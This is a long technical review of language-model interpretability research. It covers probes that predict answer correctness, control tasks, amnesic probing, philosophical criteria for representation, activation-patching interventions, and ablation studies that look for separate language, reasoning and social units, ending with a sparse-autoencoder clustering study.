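Lugoloobi and colleagues provide some evidence that probes detect more than general difficulty. They used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, and their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than those ratings did at every level of reasoning effort. However, they trained the probes on that model's own successes and failures, so the probes could have learned which kinds of problem it tends to fail.

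In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. A baseline using four crude measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on unfamiliar kinds of argument better than any probe applied before the model answered.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, on a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The researchers trained a probe to predict which multiple-choice option the model would give. When the model answered wrongly, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. When two attempts at the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each attempt's own option 54% of the time,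 about the rate expected by chance. The probe had evidently learned about the question, but little or nothing about how a particular attempt would end.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this, using probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

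A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between these two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence of what ELMo's activations contain.

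Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, describes one that assigns parts of speech at random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and looks little like natural language.

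This kind of control is also poorly suited to correctness probes. It requires the same words to appear in both training and testing, but each trivia question appears only once. If researchers labelled questions right or wrong at random, any probe would score about .5 on new questions, even if its success on the real labels were misleading.

Shortcuts are the greater danger, and Villuri and colleagues tested for them in a second task. They gave a model the premises of an argument and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. A probe had an AUROC of .96 with the premises and still scored .82 without them, so many false conclusions must have been recognisable on their own. When the false conclusions were grammatical sentences that swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored .92 with the premises and .59 without them. This larger gap is much better evidence that the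 activations reflected whether the conclusion followed.

### Information that a model never uses

Even a probe that reads exactly the intended property may be reading something the model ignores. Imagine a tiny network that judges whether film reviews are favourable, using two activations. The first is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second is 1 if the review opens with a plural subject and −1 if it opens with a singular one. The network computes

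$$P(\text{favourable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3h_1+0h_2)}}$$

A probe with a weight of 0 on *h*₁ and 4 on *h*₂ gives a probability of .98 for plural openings and .02 for singular ones, so it is always right. If we set *h*₂ to 0, the network's judgements stay at .95 for favourable reviews and .05 for unfavourable ones, so the network carries the information without using it to judge reviews. A real model might do this because the information is useful for another task.

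Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this kind of test on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it relied on from the activations. For a probe with a single list of weights **w**, the new activations are

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}$$

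They then trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process until a probe could do little better than always guessing the commonest label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
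| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe for the start of a phrase worked well compared with guessing the most common label, which would be right only 59% of the time. But removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT probably uses it. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because BERT has only 768 activations per token at each layer and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful.

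These figures come from BERT's last layer, with the words to be predicted visible in the text. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing information at one layer can't show that a model never uses it.

Removing a probe's direction can also make unused information look important. Suppose that three-quarters of the film reviews with plural openings are favourable, and three-quarters of those with singular openings are unfavourable. The average activations are (.5, 1) for plural openings and (−.5, −1) for singular ones, so a difference-of-means probe has weights of 1 and 2. It still identifies every plural correctly. But removing its direction changes the activations (1, 1) to (.4, −.2), and the network's confidence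 that such a review is favourable falls from .95 to .77. The confidence falls because the removal takes away some of the information about sentiment, but the fall could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses plurals.

Elazar and colleagues checked for this kind of damage by supplying the correct labels for the property and retraining the final stage. BERT's accuracy recovered for most properties. In the film example, however, this check would miss the mistake. Accuracy would recover there too, because the network could compute the sentiment from the remaining activations and the supplied label.

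Information can also reach a model's output without changing its answers. In the task of judging conclusions, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" all 1,200 times, though half the conclusions were false. Villuri and colleagues found that its preference for "yes" over "no" was still usually stronger when the conclusion was true, with an AUROC of .89. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. So most of what the probe had found was available without looking inside the model.

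### Harding's conditions for a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

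Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. She includes the last one because representations should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one invented example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If that is right, changing the activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun should correct the error.

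Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the information condition and proposes conditions close to the use condition, but drops the misrepresentation condition. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will still guide a driver who stays on them, so an inaccurate representation need not lead to failure. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, when a map of the city should help explain journeys along many routes.

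The correctness probe in *No Answer Needed* satisfies the information condition for several subjects, although the information may concern the question's difficulty more than the model's chance of answering correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues never altered the activations, so it is unknown whether the models use this information. The best evidence that they do comes from models that sometimes answered "I don't know" without being told they could. Probe scores were even lower for these questions than for those the models tried to answer and got wrong. This would happen if the models used the information to decide whether to answer, but also if they declined for a related reason, such as an unfamiliar name. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, which would tend to lower those scores.

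They cite an experiment in which Ferrando and colleagues did intervene on a model. Changing sparse features linked to familiar and unfamiliar names made the model refuse questions or invent answers. So something similar to the correctness direction does seem to affect whether models answer, but the experiment did not test that direction itself.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that altering activations along the directions found by error-detecting probes failed to correct answers in any of seven models. This is weak evidence that the models don't use the information the probes detect, because a signal that an answer is likely to be wrong doesn't supply the right one. A better test would move the activations towards "incorrect" and check whether the model declines more questions, expresses more doubt or reasons for longer. The paper also reports that, in models with more than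 410 million parameters, output confidence detected errors at least as well as the probes did.

The misrepresentation condition is hard to apply without evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of the highest probe scores among those it got wrong. If the model relies on this direction when deciding whether to answer, its activations misrepresented its chance of answering correctly. Otherwise, the high score is only an error by the probe.

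### Decoding combined with interventions

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) provide much stronger evidence of representation, because they changed activations and predicted the resulting answers. They gave 11 models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the prompts implied. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when the names were random strings of letters.

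The researchers then used a second prompt about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. They copied the activations for "Eve" over those for the first "Beth" in the original prompt. If a model attaches facts about relationships to names, the copied activations should still encode that Eve's mother is Daisy. If it stores names separately from places in the family, Eve should take Beth's place. The models answered as if Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol, which is what the second account predicts.

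This suggests that the activations for a person in the prompt are roughly a sum:

$$\text{activations}\approx\text{name}+\text{role}$$

To test this, Qin and colleagues recorded the activations for one name in two different roles and subtracted one set from the other. The name should cancel out and leave only the difference between the roles. They added this difference to the activations for one person in a new prompt and subtracted it from those for another. The models then usually answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

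Each attention stage produces keys, which determine where it retrieves information from, and values, which are the information it retrieves. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a few of the values linked to Alice, which created a false memory in only one direction. The models still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but now named Daisy as Beth's mother.

These results meet all of Harding's conditions. The activations carry information about the family, the models use it, and altered activations misrepresent the family in ways that show up in the answers. A model naming Daisy is also more convincing evidence than a drop in accuracy, because many kinds of damage can make a model less accurate but few would produce that specific answer. When the model could do the task, similar results held in most of the 14 settings tested, which included age comparisons and networks of biological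 interactions. The main exceptions were in a later experiment on how models combine two relationships, where some answers about family trees did not follow the usual pattern.

These interventions reveal part of the mechanism, but they don't test the component claim. A model produces new keys and values for every prompt, so replacing them changes its answers about one family but not its weights. Testing the component claim would require ablating some of the network's neurons.

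## Separate neurons for language and reasoning in language models

Brain damage can take away most of a person's language and leave their reasoning intact. Researchers can look for the same separation far more easily in a language model than in a brain, because they can ablate any part, test the model, and restore the part. Three groups have done this and reached different conclusions, partly because they disagree about what counts as a part.

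### A brain localizer for models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, then looked for units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one of the numbers that the model keeps for each token after a particular layer, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token after each layer has 131,072 units. The researchers ranked the units by *t*-statistic, which is the difference between the two average responses divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and took the top 1%.

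Setting these units to zero severely impaired the language of all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", one model continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the researchers zeroed the same number of random units instead. Zeroing even 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The language units also responded somewhat as the brain's language areas do, most strongly to real sentences and less to arithmetic or computer code.

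The method worked less well for reasoning. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems, and for social units by comparing stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Ablation suggested specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and social units in four.

Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more specialised. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried the same two localizers on models with up to 90 billion. Ablating the selected units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did more damage than ablating the selected ones. The units from the arithmetic localizer also mattered more for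 social tasks than the units from the social localizer did. Ranking units always produces a top 1%, even if none is specialised, and the social localizer ranked them using only ten stories of each kind.

The language result is stronger, but it provides only half the evidence needed for the component claim. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails any task presented in words. A patient with aphasia can solve picture puzzles, but a text-only model can't be tested without words, so the study can't show that reasoning survives the loss of language.

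### The trouble with setting activations to zero

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to the ablation itself. Activations are rarely zero, so zeroing them puts a model into a state unlike any that occurred in training, and performance may collapse whatever the units normally do. They add that a few outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that a localizer based on differences in activation is prone to select them. On this account, the "language network" could be a handful of outliers. Even recording these neurons' activations imprecisely can severely damage a model's performance.

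The general warning is sound, but the point about selection is weaker. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies both the difference between sentences and non-words and its uncertainty by 20. The *t*-statistic stays the same, so large activations alone don't make a unit more likely to be selected. Some units with large activations may still be in the top 1% for other reasons, and zeroing them would do unusual damage. Comparing the language units with random units that have equally large activations would show whether activation size explains the damage.

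Some evidence also comes from a gentler ablation, which replaces activations with their average values instead of zeroing them. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) adapted the localizer to 67 grammatical phenomena by comparing grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Zeroing the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was still larger than for random units when they used the gentler ablation. It varied greatly, though, from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

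### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead. They took their question from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which distinguishes formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They chose five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with subjects and forming the plurals of invented words, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital and tracking which box holds an object.

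The researchers treated each of five models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, as a network of attention heads and blocks of neurons joined by connections. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried activations from a changed prompt. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" became "The key on the cabinet", which needs a different verb form. They used activations from a changed prompt instead of zeros so that every activation was one the model really produces.

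The circuits were small, averaging between 0.7% and 3% of the connections, depending on the task. The researchers compared circuits using the overlap index from Kristanto's anatomical study, with connections in place of brain areas. They also measured cross-task faithfulness, or how well the circuit for one task performs another:

$$F=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{changed}}}$$

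Here *m* is a measure of performance, such as the probability of correct verbs minus that of incorrect ones. Suppose the full model scores .90 and a model run entirely on the changed prompt scores −.60. A circuit that scores .75 has a faithfulness of 1.35/1.50, or .90. If a circuit from another task scores −.45, its faithfulness is only .10. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
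|---|---|---|
| Both formal | .15 | .11 |
| Both functional | .11 | .14 |
| One of each | .11 | .01 or .05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits shows no formal language network. Two formal circuits share hardly more connections than a formal and a functional circuit do, and grouping the tasks by overlap mixes formal tasks with functional ones. But grouping them by cross-task faithfulness puts all the formal tasks together. This separation became clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole attention heads and blocks, or with neurons, instead of connections.

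Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts minor and vital connections equally and is lower when circuits differ in size. If the smallest circuit lay entirely inside one four times as large, their overlap would be only about .25. Hanna and colleagues reasonably treat cross-task faithfulness as evidence of similarity, but its median of .11 means that a circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another. The formal circuits resemble one another but are far from interchangeable.

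### Attribution patching

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied the question on a larger scale and reached a much bolder conclusion. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains, each linked to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning.

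Every item came as a minimal pair, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons that matter for a task, one could run the first version and replace each neuron's activation, one at a time, with its activation from the second. The smallest of these models has 1.3 million neurons in its feed-forward blocks (the blocks of neurons in each layer), so that would take 1.3 million runs per item. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

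$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\times\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

The bracket is the difference between neuron *i*'s activations on the two versions. The second factor, the gradient, measures how fast the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one changes as that neuron's activation changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the neurons.

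Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the prompt "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and 0.5 on the alternative "The key on the table". If each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.3, the neuron's attribution is 1.5 × 0.3, or 0.45. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" without affecting the verb has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is also zero. The estimate assumes that the preference changes linearly between the two activations, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues also replaced activations directly to check the results.

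### Overlap and ablation across 46 tasks

For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's attributions over all items and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

They then took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model did a different task, using the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of that second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. The averages for each domain are:

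| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The contrast in accuracy loss is statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. The overall figure of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and therefore accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. Weighting the four domains equally gives 19.1 instead. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they involve adding and subtracting or multiplying and dividing, whether they use two or three numbers, and whether the numbers are written in digits or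 words.

The 12.9% overlap between tasks in the same domain is modest. For two sets of equal size, it means that about 23% of the neurons in each are also in the other, so these tasks still differ in most of their top neurons. The 3.0% overlap between tasks in different domains is about 60 times the .05% expected for two random sets of this size. Some neurons probably matter for answering almost any question.

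The researchers also used an algorithm to group the tasks by overlap, without giving it the domain labels. Its groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of .78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. This is one of the study's better results, because arithmetic, logic and code mostly ended up together despite looking very different on the page. However, the algorithm had to produce exactly four groups, so the analysis doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

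All six models gave similar patterns, and Han and colleagues suggest that such separation may be a general property of intelligent systems. But all six are transformers trained to predict text, so their similarity is limited evidence for that claim. One explanation for specialisation in brains is that using few neurons at a time saves energy. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so specialisation evidently doesn't require pressure to save energy. Han and colleagues propose that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

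### Do the domains reflect reasoning or vocabulary?

Physical questions mention objects and social ones mention feelings, so neurons that respond to a topic might produce the same groups. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. It chose correctly on both versions of 77% of language items, but of fewer than 10% of items in each other domain. The neurons for its tasks still overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as between them, but most of this difference came from language. Without the language tasks, the factor was 1.6 and barely significant.

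The comparison with GPT-2 shows that the items and the method don't produce the full pattern in every model. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that vocabulary explains the pattern. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem, so there was little successful behaviour for attribution patching to explain. A much larger model also has much richer representations of topics, whether or not it uses them to reason.

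A second control measured the similarity of the prompts directly. Groups of tasks with similar sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that capture a text's meaning) matched the domains with an index of .39, about half the figure for neurons. Groups based on cruder measures matched less closely. Being in the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after adjusting for each measure, but the coefficient was only .14 with sentence embeddings, compared with .38 to .47 with the cruder measures.

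These comparisons use only the prompts, whereas the attributions come from the last token before the answer. A neuron that raises the probability of numbers in general, without doing any calculation, could help with arithmetic, number sequences and code that prints a number, and so make those tasks overlap. It couldn't explain why logic belongs with them, since the logic answers are words or formulas. Format could also contribute to the overlap, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Tasks that combine the format and answers of one domain with the reasoning of another would separate these explanations.

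### How much ability is lost?

Replacing an activation with its value from the alternative problem doesn't merely remove information. It supplies information that points to the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried average values and zeros in one model with 32 billion parameters. Each cell gives the accuracy loss within the domain and then the loss in other domains:

| Domain | Values from the alternative | Average values | Zeros |
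|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is greater within the domain in every cell, so the pattern doesn't depend on the kind of ablation, although the size of the effect does. Replacing the neurons' activations with their average values lowers physical reasoning by 1.8 points, which is too little to count as losing the ability. Most of the large effect in the first column must therefore come from misleading activations, and other neurons can evidently make up for most of the loss when these ones are only uninformative.

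Ablating more neurons does more damage but is less selective. In the same model, replacing the activations of the top 5% with values from the alternative lowered performance by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. Across all six models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them fell from 5.4 for the top 0.05% of neurons to 1.4 for the top 5%. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since larger sets drawn from the same neurons must overlap more. Even so, "largely distinct" describes only the few most influential neurons for each task, not all the neurons the task uses.

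Minimal pairs also hide some of the neurons that tasks share, because attribution patching can find only neurons whose activations differ between the two prompts. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 4.0 on both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and the model might be unable to add without it. Replacing 4.0 with 4.0 changes nothing, so the neuron's attribution is zero. If such neurons serve all four domains, the study will make the domains look more separate than they are. The ablations with zeros don't correct this, because they remove only neurons that attribution patching had already selected. The analysis also leaves out the attention heads, which bring together information from different parts of the prompt.

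The comparison with the brain is looser than the four labels suggest. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each network in general, and they point out that nobody has scanned people's brains during many of these tasks. The finding that the tasks form groups in the models still holds, but the match between those groups and human brain networks is partly a prediction.

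### Why the studies disagree

The localizer measures only the first factor in the attribution formula, the difference in activation between two conditions, so it can select units that don't affect the answer. Attribution patching multiplies this difference by the gradient, so it selects neurons by their estimated effect on the output. This probably explains why Jamaa and colleagues found no specialised units for mathematics even in very large models, while Han and colleagues found neurons that selectively affected it.

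Those two studies also ablated different things. The units in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study were entries in a list of numbers that each layer adds to. Zeroing an entry erases everything the earlier layers added to it, including information unrelated to language. The other study ablated feed-forward neurons, which removes only those neurons' contributions to the list.

Han and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues reach different results partly because they use different thresholds for counting a part of the model as involved in a task. Hanna and colleagues' formal language circuits overlapped with each other 1.4 times as much as with functional ones (.15 against .11). The 46-task study found the same ratio for the top 5% of neurons. The comparison is rough, because one ratio concerns connections and the other neurons, but it suggests that a task's most influential parts are more specialised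 than the larger set needed to preserve its performance. A circuit must include everything the task needs, however general, and every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's feed-forward blocks.

The choice of tasks also affects how much overlap a study finds. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test agreement, and three of those test versions of the same rule, which requires "these dishes" instead of "these dish". Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found that agreement is unusual in how much its tests overlap. Two tests of this rule shared an average of 69% of their units, and different kinds of agreement shared 15–23%. Agreement shared only 6–8% with other kinds of grammar, and two tests involving quantifiers, such as "fewer than", had little in common. A set of mostly agreement tasks will therefore make language look like a unified system. Hanna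 and colleagues chose more varied formal tasks, which may be why those tasks overlapped less.

Model size could also contribute. The circuit study stopped at 8 billion parameters because its method needs a lot of memory, and some of its models did poorly on some functional tasks. Running both methods on the same models and tasks would show how much size matters.

### Social reasoning, object tracking and aphasia

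A story about a false belief also tests the ability to keep track of objects, because predicting where Tom will look for his keys requires remembering where they were when he left. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, built a much larger social localizer than earlier studies had used, with 1,400 stories and questions, and zeroed the units it found in 20 models. Performance on tests of reasoning about other minds and of implied meaning, such as irony, fell slightly more than when they zeroed the same number of the least responsive units. But in the models they checked, zeroing the units found by two of the localizers harmed entity tracking (following which object is in which box) about as much as it harmed social reasoning.

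That weakens the case for a separate social component. Han and colleagues had no entity-tracking task, and most of their social tasks concerned emotions, relationships and norms, so their study could easily have missed this kind of sharing. The evidence from Tsvilodub and colleagues is also limited, because they ablated units by setting activations to zero, and ablating the selected units did clearly more damage than the control ablation for only three of their eight localizers. They also could not establish that ablation damaged the understanding of implied meaning more than general language ability.

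*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also reports sharing within language itself. The researchers tried to give models two types of aphasia: Broca's, in which speech is halting and fragmented, and Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained a classifier on transcripts of patients retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich, then searched 11 models for attention heads whose removal made the model's own retelling or explanation resemble one type or the other.

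They could usually find such heads, but the Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions in the same model shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. Only one of 184 answers to prompts that the search had not used showed the intended type, although the models' language was generally worse. The search seems to have found heads that, when lesioned, made one answer look like the intended type, not heads that handle grammar or meaning.

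We would expect overlapping deficits from a single language component, since in people the same areas of the language network process both grammar and word meaning. But the damage wasn't confined to language. The typical lesion also more than halved the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice questions about history and world facts. As with the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues, we can't tell whether the models had lost the knowledge or could no longer read the questions.

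### Which component claims survive

The best-supported component is narrower than language. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on other kinds of task. The physical and social questions were written in English, so a model that could no longer understand English would have failed them. The ablated neurons must therefore do something more limited, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The units that the original localizer found may be closer to what a model needs to read, but ablating them impairs every task posed in words. Neither study has found a part whose removal eliminates language as a whole but leaves reasoning intact. Sums written in digits would be a fair test of whether reasoning survives, since a model without its language units might still complete "132 − 129 =".

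The evidence for formal reasoning is the next strongest. Its neurons are selective under all three kinds of ablation, and they connect tasks as different as logic and code. But the model lost only 8 points when these neurons were set to their average values, so most of the ability must survive without them. The evidence for physical reasoning is weaker. For social reasoning, the selective damage in the six models was not statistically significant, and the results on entity tracking suggest that some of what it uses is not social.

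Even for formal reasoning, the results could occur without one component that every task in the domain uses. Neurons could be like the small elements in Thomson's sampling theory, with similar tasks sharing many of them. Addition might share some with multiplication, and multiplication might share others with code, without any being essential to all three. Overlap would then be greater within domains, and ablating the neurons for one task would harm similar tasks, as Han and colleagues found. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could ablate only the neurons that half of the tasks in a domain have in common, and see whether all of the remaining tasks fail or only the most similar ones.

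## Grouping a model's internal features into capabilities: NeuroCogMap

The studies of neurons for language and reasoning began with tasks that researchers had already sorted into domains. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, started instead with a model's internal features. They grouped thousands of these features by the sentences that activate them, named each group, and then linked the groups to 45 capabilities, such as code generation and logical reasoning.

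### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so Sun and colleagues grouped features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features, drawn from a much larger set:

$$\mathbf{h}\approx\mathbf{b}+a_1\mathbf{d}_1+a_2\mathbf{d}_2+\dots$$

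Here **h** is the list of numbers the model keeps for one token after one layer, and **b** is a constant list of the same length. Each feature has a fixed direction **d** and an activation *a*, which is zero for most features on any one token. The autoencoder computes each *a* from a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**. Training adjusts the weights and directions so that **b** plus the sum of every *a* times its **d** stays close to **h** with few features active. It doesn't change the language model.

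Suppose **h** is (3, 4) and **b** is zero. An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two active features, with activations of 3 and 4. A larger autoencoder that also has the direction (.6, .8) needs only one, with an activation of 5. Both describe **h** exactly. The features an autoencoder finds therefore depend on its dictionary size (the number of features it has) as well as on the model.

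### From features to 270 clusters

For Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, Sun and colleagues used published autoencoders for all 26 layers. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, which makes about 426,000 in total. They ran the model on questions and answers from dozens of benchmarks and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each sentence of the answers.

They dropped features that were active in 3% of sentences or fewer, and then the less selective half of those that remained. Their measure of selectivity is

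$$G=1-\frac{\text{mean}(a)^2}{\text{mean}(a^2)}$$

A feature with an activation of 2 on every sentence has a *G* of 0. If a feature's activation is 2 on one sentence in ten and 0 on the others, its *G* is 1 − .04/.4, or .9. The filter kept about 26,000 features, 6% of the total. It probably dropped any feature needed for every task, so the method is likely to miss whatever the capabilities have in common. The minimal pairs that Han and colleagues used had a similar limitation.

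An algorithm then clustered features that respond to the same sentences, with a small penalty for combining features from distant layers. Sun and colleagues call the clusters parcels, after the regions of a brain atlas.

Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 from 10 to 300 clusters and chose 270, which had the highest combined score (.771). How well the clusters separate counts for 40% of that score, how good their descriptions are for 30%, and how rarely two descriptions coincide for 30%. The last two were judged with the help of a language model. They rescaled each part so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, so the .771 is relative to the other candidates and doesn't measure how distinct the clusters are. They acknowledge that the description scores only helped them choose a convenient level of detail. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number was 240.

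NeuroCogMap checked that its clusters were coherent by using embeddings to compare the meanings of the ten texts that activated each cluster most. The average similarity was .638 within clusters and .433 between them. The reported test statistic, 36,585, is the maximum possible for 270 clusters, so similarity was higher within than between for every cluster.

That result is very consistent, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The algorithm clustered features that respond to the same sentences, and sentences from one benchmark resemble each other anyway. Repeating the comparison with random groups of features would show how much the clustering adds.

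### Naming the clusters

A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, named each cluster based on its keywords, the benchmarks its sentences came from and up to 50 of those sentences. Three human raters checked 60 of the descriptions and accepted 52 fully and four partly. They judged whether each description fitted the examples, which is easier than establishing what the cluster does in the model.

Many of the names describe the benchmarks more than any cognitive function. There are clusters for birthday parties, bedtime, playgrounds and toys, presumably because one of the datasets consists of simple children's stories. Another is for comparing numbers in reports of American football. Three clusters are named "Basic Arithmetic Reasoning" and three others "Fact Retrieval", even though the researchers had chosen the number of clusters partly to avoid redundancy.

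A better test is to use the descriptions to predict which clusters a new text will activate. On 40 held-out datasets, these predictions beat every baseline. In Gemma2-9B-IT, a larger model trained to follow instructions, they had a correlation of .210 with the actual activity, compared with .150 for the best baseline. In Llama, the figures were .270 and .170. The descriptions therefore have some predictive value, but even a correlation of .270 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

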